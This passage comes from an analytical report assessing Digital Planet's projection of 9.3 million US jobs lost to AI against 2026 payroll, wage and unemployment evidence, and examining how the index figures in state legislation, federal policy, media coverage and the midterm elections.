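Goldman's count includes only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI. It leaves out jobs lost when a firm freezes hiring, quietly drops a vacancy or doesn't replace people who leave. Digital Planet expects many of the losses to happen in these ways.

The count can also overstate AI's effect. A company may attribute layoffs to AI because that sounds better to investors than weak sales. Or it may cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not AI can do their work. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) reports that Oracle began layoffs in March 2026 that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 people while it increased spending on AI data centres. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, said in April that even if AI isn't replacing individual jobs, it is taking the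 money for them. The index estimates only the jobs lost because AI does the work.

The number of layoffs attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. Employers cited AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI didn't become less capable over the summer, so the drop must reflect companies' decisions and how they explained them. A rise or fall in announced layoffs is therefore weak evidence of a change in automation.

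The low number of layoffs today also doesn't rule out many later. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to make layoffs due to automation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*), and there was no downturn in 2026. New claims for unemployment insurance were below 200,000 a week in mid-September, and the labour economist Guy Berger described layoffs as "really low" (Berger, 2026, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*). Goldman expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

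### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of a change is in the hiring of young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated their payroll study in August 2026 with data up to June. They use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, and follow the same firms from January 2021. These firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and track employment in each group by age.

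Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young people's employment in the exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

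Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job displacement. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as the rate for other young workers, but hiring of young workers into exposed jobs lagged.

This matches Digital Planet's expectation that AI would affect entry-level hiring first. But the Stanford researchers had published the pattern in August 2025, seven months before the index came out, so the match doesn't count as a successful prediction.

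The effect is also small compared with the index's total. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. With a 21-point difference in growth, the shortfall is at most

10% × 57% × 21% = 1.2% of all jobs in the sample

over three and a half years, even if AI caused all of it. The median scenario requires a loss of 6% of jobs within five years at most. It can't come true through fewer junior hires alone unless the gap becomes several times larger or spreads to older workers.

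The payroll data also cast doubt on the index's use of one national loss rate for each occupation. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast, but by only 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It also fell most in states where people use Claude most. The mix of occupations within the exposed group differs between regions, which may explain some of the variation. If the rest comes from faster AI adoption in some regions, the index underestimates the difference in job losses between cities such as San Jose and San Antonio.

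### Other explanations for the gap

Interest rates began rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and Google economists argued that this explained the fall in young people's employment, according to Fortune (2026). Other critics pointed to overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic, remote work, and disrupted education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adjusting for each one. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with records going back to 2018.

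| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and then fell. However, the researchers measured sensitivity using rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected goods-producing industries. Their measure may not capture how the 2022 increases affected software companies that depended on cheap finance.

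Earlier over-hiring in technology doesn't explain the gap either. The gap stays essentially the same when computer occupations are excluded and shrinks only slightly when technology firms are excluded. Remote work is harder to rule out. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that it accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring. The payroll data don't show this, probably because the data sources differ.

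Education is the most serious objection. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as lost learning during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The researchers treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. They also found that exposed jobs did worse among occupations with few graduates, which suggests that education isn't the whole explanation.

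During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, then fell by about 30 points from its mid-2020 peak. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. The remaining 17 came after late 2022 and took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. A return to normal would not explain this further fall, and its timing supports AI as one cause but does not prove it.

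Employment data could show a false decline if firms gave the same people new job titles that are classified as different occupations. The researchers found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between exposure groups. This check works for broad groups but not for single occupations. If an employer renames its programmers "software developers", the number of programmers falls even though nobody has lost a job.

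The gap between the most and least exposed fifths may not be as large across the whole country as in the payroll sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the gap was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, and the true figure could have been zero. The payroll sample gave 13.2 points for a comparable period. The evidence is strongest for professional, information and financial services, where the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points, and where Digital Planet projects its highest losses.

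### Tests with the index's own kinds of data

Several studies use the same types of chatbot data as the index, so they are better tests of its method than studies based on expert ratings.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth with three measures from Anthropic's records together: overall Claude use in an occupation, the share of that use classed as automation, and the share classed as augmentation. They pooled three releases, including the September 2025 one that Digital Planet used. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 8 points lower in occupations with an automation share one standard deviation higher. The association weakened with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. The augmentation share had no clear relationship with employment for young people and a small positive one for workers over 40.

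This supports Digital Planet's decision to count only automated conversations, and it further weakens the "displacement pipeline" claim. The index doesn't distinguish workers by age, which has so far made more difference than anything else.

In a Chicago Fed working paper, Broady and colleagues use the Copilot study instead. They tracked official job counts and pay from 2019 to 2024 for 38 of the occupations with the highest AI applicability, meaning those whose work activities Copilot handled most often and most successfully.

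| | High AI applicability (38 occupations) | Low AI applicability (35 occupations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in jobs, 2019 to 2024 | +4.1% | −1.3% |
| Change in average pay, 2019 to 2024 | +21.7% | +25.2% |
| Change in pay, 2023 | +4.5% | +13.4% |
| Change in pay, 2024 | +2.75% | +6.5% |

They conclude that exposure doesn't automatically lead to job loss. That is a fair reading, but the period is a poor test of AI's effect on jobs. ChatGPT had been available for only about a year and a half of the five years, and the pandemic dominated the rest. Employment in the exposed group peaked in 2023 and fell from 8.66 million to 8.62 million in 2024. The pay figures also don't account for inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 23% over the five years, so real pay in the exposed occupations hardly changed.

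In July 2026, the investment firm Apollo published *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), which uses more recent data. Edlich and Slok divided 321 occupations into high- and low-exposure groups according to Claude use, then compared how wages and employment changed in each group after ChatGPT's release, using data from 2015 to 2025. This method removes any fixed difference between occupations and any change that affects all of them equally. They found no detectable effect on employment, but a "6.7% decline in real wage growth" in the high-exposure occupations.

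That phrase is ambiguous. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) reported it as 6.7 percentage points of growth, while a literal reading would give a trivial change, such as growth of 1.87% instead of 2%. It most plausibly means that pay ended up about 6.7% lower than it otherwise would have been, because Edlich and Slok estimate that 5.8 million workers lose $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary.

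The losses were largest among the lowest-paid workers. The shortfall was 10.7% in the bottom quarter of occupations by pay and 5.4% and 4.0% in the middle two quarters, with no significant effect in the top quarter, according to The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls*. This is almost the reverse of the index, in which well-paid analysts and programmers lose most.

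The comparison group is also a reason for caution about the cause, because it includes cooks, cleaners and other manual workers, whose pay rose quickly after the pandemic when employers were short of staff. The Chicago Fed figures show how large those rises were in 2023. Low-paid office workers could have fallen behind them even if AI had no effect.

A separate study, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), also found lower pay but no detectable change in employment. It compared occupations within industries using OEWS data. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of AI exposure was associated with 4.9% lower wages. In data from the company Revelio, starting wages were almost 11% lower.

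By contrast, the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by AI exposure, including for new hires. Its data come mainly from larger firms and exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. The results on employment are more consistent, since none of the studies detects a general fall across exposed occupations.

If AI is mostly lowering pay, the index's income figure misses most of the harm, because it counts only the pay of jobs that disappear. Apollo's figure so far, $28 billion a year, is less than 4% of the $757 billion in the index's median scenario.

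### Unemployment and new graduates

Sources disagree on whether unemployment has risen in exposed occupations. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that workers whose tasks Claude often automates had seen no relative rise in unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that McCrory also didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. His view contradicts the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, although a company selling automation also benefits from reassuring the public.

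Barış Kaymak of the Cleveland Fed reached a different result in November. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young people. It rose because unemployed workers took longer to find jobs, not because more people lost them. The results may differ because Kaymak measured exposure by what AI can do, while McCrory measured it by what people use Claude for. Kaymak's explanation fits the payroll data well, since slower hiring makes job searches longer.

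The evidence on new graduates is mixed too. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's monthly household survey and found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Adding people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by subject. For those with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

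Both results can be true, because a fall in employment among computing graduates may barely change the average for all graduates, and a graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed. The unemployment rate is therefore a weak test of whether AI is closing off particular careers.

The Budget Lab at Yale looks for a broader change by tracking how quickly the mix of occupations has shifted since ChatGPT's release. Its researchers explained in an article for Brookings that automation at scale would leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk. Their analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear sign of AI in the changing mix of jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). These findings are evidence against large job losses so far. They are much weaker evidence about young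 workers, because a shortfall of about 1% of jobs could easily be hidden by normal changes in a national total.

Goldman's researchers do see an effect in particular industries, with weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. They also find a statistically significant link between higher AI adoption and slower payroll growth outside manufacturing. In August they described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", and in late October Goldman warned in a memo that they had spread to finance, telecoms and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). Most of these fields rank high in the index, which gives some support to its ordering of jobs, if not to its totals.

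### The occupations at the top of the ranking

It is too early to test the index's projections for programmers, writers and web designers against official employment counts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its OEWS estimates for each May about a year later, so the first count taken after the index's launch, for May 2026, is due in 2027. Each estimate also combines surveys spread over three years, so a sudden fall in employment shows up gradually.

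Employment in exposed occupations was already moving in different directions between 2019 and 2024. The number of market research analysts and marketing specialists grew by 27%, according to Broady and colleagues. The index projects that this occupation will lose 35% of its jobs, which would be a sharp reversal. The number of technical writers grew by 9%, while proofreaders declined by 33% and telemarketers by 51%. A further decline in proofreading would be weaker evidence for the index than a decline in market research, because proofreading may have been shrinking for reasons that predate chatbots.

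The next table shows the future employment counts that would match the index's estimates. It assumes that each occupation shrinks by a constant percentage every year and that nothing else changes employment.

| Occupation | Projected loss | Smaller by spring 2028 if the loss takes two years | Smaller by spring 2028 if it takes five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writers and authors | 57% | 57% | 29% |
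| Computer programmers | 55% | 55% | 27% |
| Web and digital interface designers | 55% | 55% | 27% |
| Web developers | 46% | 46% | 22% |
| Market research analysts | 35% | 35% | 16% |

Even in the five-year column, the declines are 8 to 16% a year, which would be easy to notice. If losses start slowly, as Digital Planet thinks possible, the figures for 2028 would be smaller.

### Readings to watch by 2028

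The index came out in March 2026, so its horizon runs from March 2028 to March 2031. Data up to late 2026 cover at most eight months after its release. They can show whether a decline has begun but can't rule out a later one.

The employment data make the fastest version of the median scenario unlikely. Losing 9.3 million jobs over two years at an even pace would have meant losing about 3 million by November. Growth elsewhere could have hidden some of that loss, but a loss of that size should have been visible in the most exposed occupations. In the payroll data, employment of 35- to 40-year-olds up to June grew at nearly the same rate in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

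A five-year path is still possible. Firms are adopting AI faster than they expected. By late 2026, 25% of American workplaces were using it, 2.3 percentage points more than they had predicted six months earlier. Another 28% expected to start within six months.

The age pattern in the payroll data will probably be the earliest useful evidence, because the data come out monthly. The index would gain support if the gap spread from workers in their early twenties to those in their thirties and forties, and if exposed occupations began to shrink outright. If the gap stayed limited to young workers, that would count against the median scenario, because there are too few of them to account for 9.3 million lost jobs.

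If the median scenario is on course, the official counts for May 2027, due in 2028, should show employment of writers, web developers and market research analysts falling clearly relative to other occupations. Programmers are better counted together with software developers, which removes the effect of changed job titles. If employment in most of these occupations is stable or growing, the projected percentages will be very hard to defend, even with three years left.

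A recession before then would make the data harder to interpret, since downturns can eliminate office jobs regardless of AI. Employment after the recession would be more informative. If sales at firms in exposed fields recovered but staffing did not, while other employers started hiring again, that would fit Briggs's account of delayed automation and be the strongest evidence for the index so far.

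## How the index is used in politics and policy

Digital Planet also uses the index to argue that the states with the most to lose from AI are already trying to regulate it and that the federal government is telling them to stop. Chakravorti has since argued that office workers whose jobs are threatened by AI could decide American elections.

### Do states at risk pass more AI laws?

The report by Digital Planet claims that the states most at risk "legislate 4x more on AI" than the safest ones. This sounds as if lawmakers are responding to the threat to jobs, but the bills it counted have little to do with jobs. The appendix by Digital Planet lists three kinds:

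- bills that regulate how state agencies use AI
- bills that regulate automated decisions, particularly in benefits and other human services
- bills that create a chief AI officer or a similar role

A bill requiring a person to review automated denials of food aid would count. Bills that fund retraining or require companies to report AI layoffs don't fit any of the three categories. The count also seems to include bills that never became law, since the main report refers to legislation "either passed or proposed".

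Several other differences between states could explain the ratio, including how many bills each legislature considers. If one state considers 4,000 bills a year and another considers 1,000, and 0.5% of the bills in each concern AI, the first has 20 AI bills and the second has five, a ratio of four to one.

A large technology sector is an even likelier explanation. The index projects high job losses for states with many programmers and analysts, and those states also have more companies, researchers and officials who know about AI and take an interest in regulating it. Wealth could matter too. Massachusetts and Maryland, near the top of the ranking, are much richer than Mississippi and Louisiana, near the bottom, and can afford more of the digital services that such bills regulate.

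Party politics may also be a factor. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in a September poll of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly. Many of the states at the top of the ranking lean Democratic, and many at the bottom lean Republican.

The District of Columbia doesn't fit the pattern. It has the highest projected loss but no major AI legislation. Digital Planet attributes this to its status as a federal district, but the District has an elected council that can pass laws.

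A fairer test would compare states with similar incomes and technology sectors by the share of their bills that concern AI, and would count bills about employment separately. Without such a test, the ratio doesn't show that job risk makes states regulate AI.

### The executive order against state AI laws

The federal pressure that Digital Planet describes comes from a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In the order, he also threatened to withhold money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. When the index came out, the government was expected to soon name the state laws it considered "onerous".

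A president can't cancel a state law by order, so Digital Planet's report goes too far when it describes the order in one place as "preempting" state legislation. The order pressures states through lawsuits and funding, but a state can keep enforcing its law unless a court blocks the law, Congress overrides it or the state gives in.

The order also calls for a federal law that would override state AI rules, except those on states' own purchase and use of AI. Most of the bills in Digital Planet's count seem to fall under this exemption. The exemption doesn't protect them from lawsuits, but it makes the "collision" Chakravorti describes between threatened states and Washington look less direct.

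The dispute was still unsettled in late 2026, and the order had not ended state rules on AI and jobs. The November elections renewed questions about the states' authority over AI, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. In December, three states required employers to disclose AI's part in layoffs, as Giella (2026) reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

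### Unemployment benefits and wage insurance

Digital Planet's recommendations for governments include a wider safety net, company reporting and retraining. American unemployment insurance mainly covers employees, so a freelance designer who loses clients usually gets nothing. Digital Planet recommends extending this insurance to gig, contract and part-time workers. The index can't be used to estimate how many freelancers would need it, because its job counts leave out the self-employed.

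Congress is also considering longer unemployment benefits. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to double them to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, as reported in CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The extension would help an analyst who needs most of a year to find work, but it would do little for graduates who can't find a first job, because benefits depend on previous earnings. Slower hiring of young people is the clearest change in the employment data so far.

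Wage insurance helps people who find new work at lower pay. If a programmer earning $80,000 loses that job and takes another at $60,000, a scheme covering half the gap would pay $10,000 a year for a limited time. Digital Planet suggests building on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. That programme paid half the gap for up to two years, with a maximum of $10,000 in total, but only to workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000, so the programmer in this example would have received nothing. The jobs at risk in the index pay about $81,000 on average, so a version for workers who lose jobs to AI would need a much higher pay limit, and probably no minimum age.

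The evidence for wage insurance is encouraging. In a 2024 study, the economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit of the trade programme. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The researchers estimated that the scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on other benefits. But these workers were around 50 and had lost their jobs to trade. A 30-year-old programmer might respond differently, especially if AI were eliminating many similar jobs at the same time.

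### Retraining for named occupations

Digital Planet argues that retraining works best when designed for specific occupations. It presents the index as a way to choose them, since 26 occupations account for half the projected losses. It also proposes grants for companies that adopt AI, provided they retrain exposed workers and protect their jobs during training. It cites programmes in Missouri and Minnesota as models.

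Research on retraining has produced mixed results. A large randomised trial of federal job training, run by the research firm Mathematica, found that access to funded training didn't raise earnings in the 30 months after people enrolled. Programmes aimed at particular industries have done better, with Lawrence Katz and colleagues finding substantial, lasting gains in earnings when they reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes. The Goldman Sachs study of workers displaced by technology also found better wages among those who retrained, although those workers may have had better prospects anyway.

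The successful programmes chose occupations where employers needed people and trained applicants for those jobs. Their results support this kind of targeting, but the index identifies occupations that people may have to leave. Because it excludes new jobs, it contains little information about which occupations they should move to. The programmes also screened their applicants and mostly served low-wage workers, so the gains may not carry over to experienced analysts. A government that wants to use the index for retraining would have to combine it with data on vacancies and on which workers would cope worst with losing their jobs.

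### Company reporting

Digital Planet wants the Bureau of Labor Statistics to add questions about AI to its regular surveys. It also wants a requirement that listed companies and public agencies report layoffs, new hiring and reduced hiring caused by AI. It urges Congress to pass a bill on reporting AI layoffs introduced by Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. The bill had not led to a national requirement by December 2026, when Giella described disclosure as a rule in only three states.

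The main count of AI-related job cuts currently relies on the reasons companies choose to give. According to Giella, employers cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts, compared with 54,694 in the same period of 2025. That is about 13,000 a month, still less than a tenth of the median scenario's five-year pace. AI-related cuts rose again in November after three quiet months, and this time consumer goods makers and insurers cited AI, as did technology companies.

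A legal duty to report would make companies use the same definitions, but it would still be hard to tell which job losses AI caused. If a firm introduces AI, loses a big customer and leaves ten vacancies unfilled, nobody can easily determine how many of the ten are due to AI. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic candidates, supports exploring rules on AI layoffs but acknowledged at a Newsweek event that they would be hard to enforce for this reason. Reduced hiring is even harder to attribute than layoffs because there are no dismissed workers to count.

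The reports would still be useful if they included plain facts, such as the number of staff in each occupation and the date a company introduced AI. Researchers could then compare companies that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late, without relying on anyone's explanation.

### How the 9.3 million figure travelled

The report describes 9.3 million jobs as "at risk" in a scenario, with a range of 2.7 to 19.5 million. Some coverage presented this as a prediction. Digital Planet's April 2026 bulletin lists a New York Post headline with the words "9 million American workers to be displaced by bots in 5 years". The headline omits the range and the scenario, and it refers to displaced workers instead of lost jobs, although some of the jobs would disappear without dismissals.

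Other coverage varied in accuracy. Search Engine Journal attributed the number to a "median adoption scenario" and called the figures model projections. In Massachusetts, the Pioneer Institute's *AI Job Displacement and Employer Hesitancy* opened with 9.3 million jobs "at risk" and the correct $757 billion, but omitted the range. On 11 May, *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt* (Angelo, 2026) repeated the error of pairing the 9.3 million with the $200 billion from the slower scenario.

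The exaggeration began with The Fletcher School's launch statement, not with journalists. In it, Chakravorti said the question was "no longer whether AI will displace significant numbers of workers", and the statement described "expected" job losses as a "wipeout". It gave the full range and explained that the number depends on how AI is adopted, but it left out the report's warning that the results are not a forecast.

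### The "Wired Belt" and the swing states

In *America's coming revolt is in the 'wired belt'* (Financial Times, April 2026), Chakravorti compares office workers threatened by AI with the factory workers whose anger helped elect Trump. He argues that writers, programmers and marketing analysts have the professional networks and media skills that laid-off factory workers lacked. He thinks they could turn out in large numbers in the 2026 midterms and be decisive by 2028, especially in suburban counties around Philadelphia, Atlanta and Phoenix.

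His main figure is that seven swing states contain one-sixth of the vulnerable jobs, with $119.5 billion in income. The seven states usually called swing states (Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin) have about 18% of the US population, so their share of vulnerable jobs is slightly smaller than their share of the population. The index doesn't show that AI threatens swing states more than others. Many of the places with the highest losses, such as San Jose, Boston and Seattle, are in states that Democrats win easily.

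The argument depends more on how close the elections are. Trump won Wisconsin by roughly 29,000 votes in 2024. If 150,000 people in such a state lost their jobs to AI and about one in ten of them switched from the winning side to the losing one, the margin would disappear. But any issue that affects 150,000 voters could decide an election that close. The affected workers would also have to shift their votes in the same direction, and neither party has won them over. In the September poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

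Job losses on the scale the index projects had not happened by November 2026, so the midterms could only show whether fear of them was enough to influence voters. Chakravorti had told Angelo that it should be, if people began "connecting the dots".

### AI in the November 2026 midterms

The polls offer little evidence of a revolt over jobs. Mills quotes Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, who says only 1% of voters chose AI as the issue that drove their vote, the lowest share of any option. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

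These questions can understate concern about AI because voters have to pick one issue. A designer who fears losing work to AI might well answer "the economy". Buchanan also found that voters wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centres, as well as health insurers and drug companies. Mamo heard young union members in Michigan worry that AI would ruin the careers they were starting.

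Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, were a much more visible issue. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. But voters' objections included electricity bills, water use and the environment, so these results are weak evidence of voters' views on jobs. In focus groups, people complained about how few jobs data centres bring, describing them as places where "nobody actually works".

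An analysis in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans (87%) who had lost by the time of publication were AI "boosters" on its scorecard of votes and statements. The figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans. The scorecard also covers data centres, regulation and national security, so it doesn't isolate concern about jobs.

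A direct test of Chakravorti's argument would compare similar suburbs to see whether those with higher projected job losses moved further from their 2024 election results. It would need to adjust for education, because graduates' votes can shift for reasons other than AI.

### Acting now or waiting for better evidence

In Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of statements supporting his bill, former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo urges lawmakers to "begin to act now" so that workers aren't left behind as they were in the past. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, adds that policy on internet platforms came years after the consequences. The bill would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay for a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to Senator Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure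 Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).

Others want to know more first. In July 2026 two senators, one from each party, called for better data on AI and work (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts*, 2026). Experts told Roll Call that the biggest change might be in the tasks people do at work, not mass unemployment. If they are right, a large programme for unemployed workers would be aimed at the wrong problem. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* takes a middle position. It favours targeted, adaptable policies over sweeping intervention because it predicts uneven effects.

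Governments could adopt some policies without trusting the index's estimate of 9.3 million job losses. Wage insurance pays out only when people take lower-paid jobs, and Wyden's longer benefits would start only if unemployment jumped, so both would cost little if the losses never came. Company reporting would help to show whether the estimate is right. Retraining people out of named occupations is riskier because it depends on the index being right about which occupations will lose jobs, and the first official job counts that could test this aren't due until 2027 and 2028.
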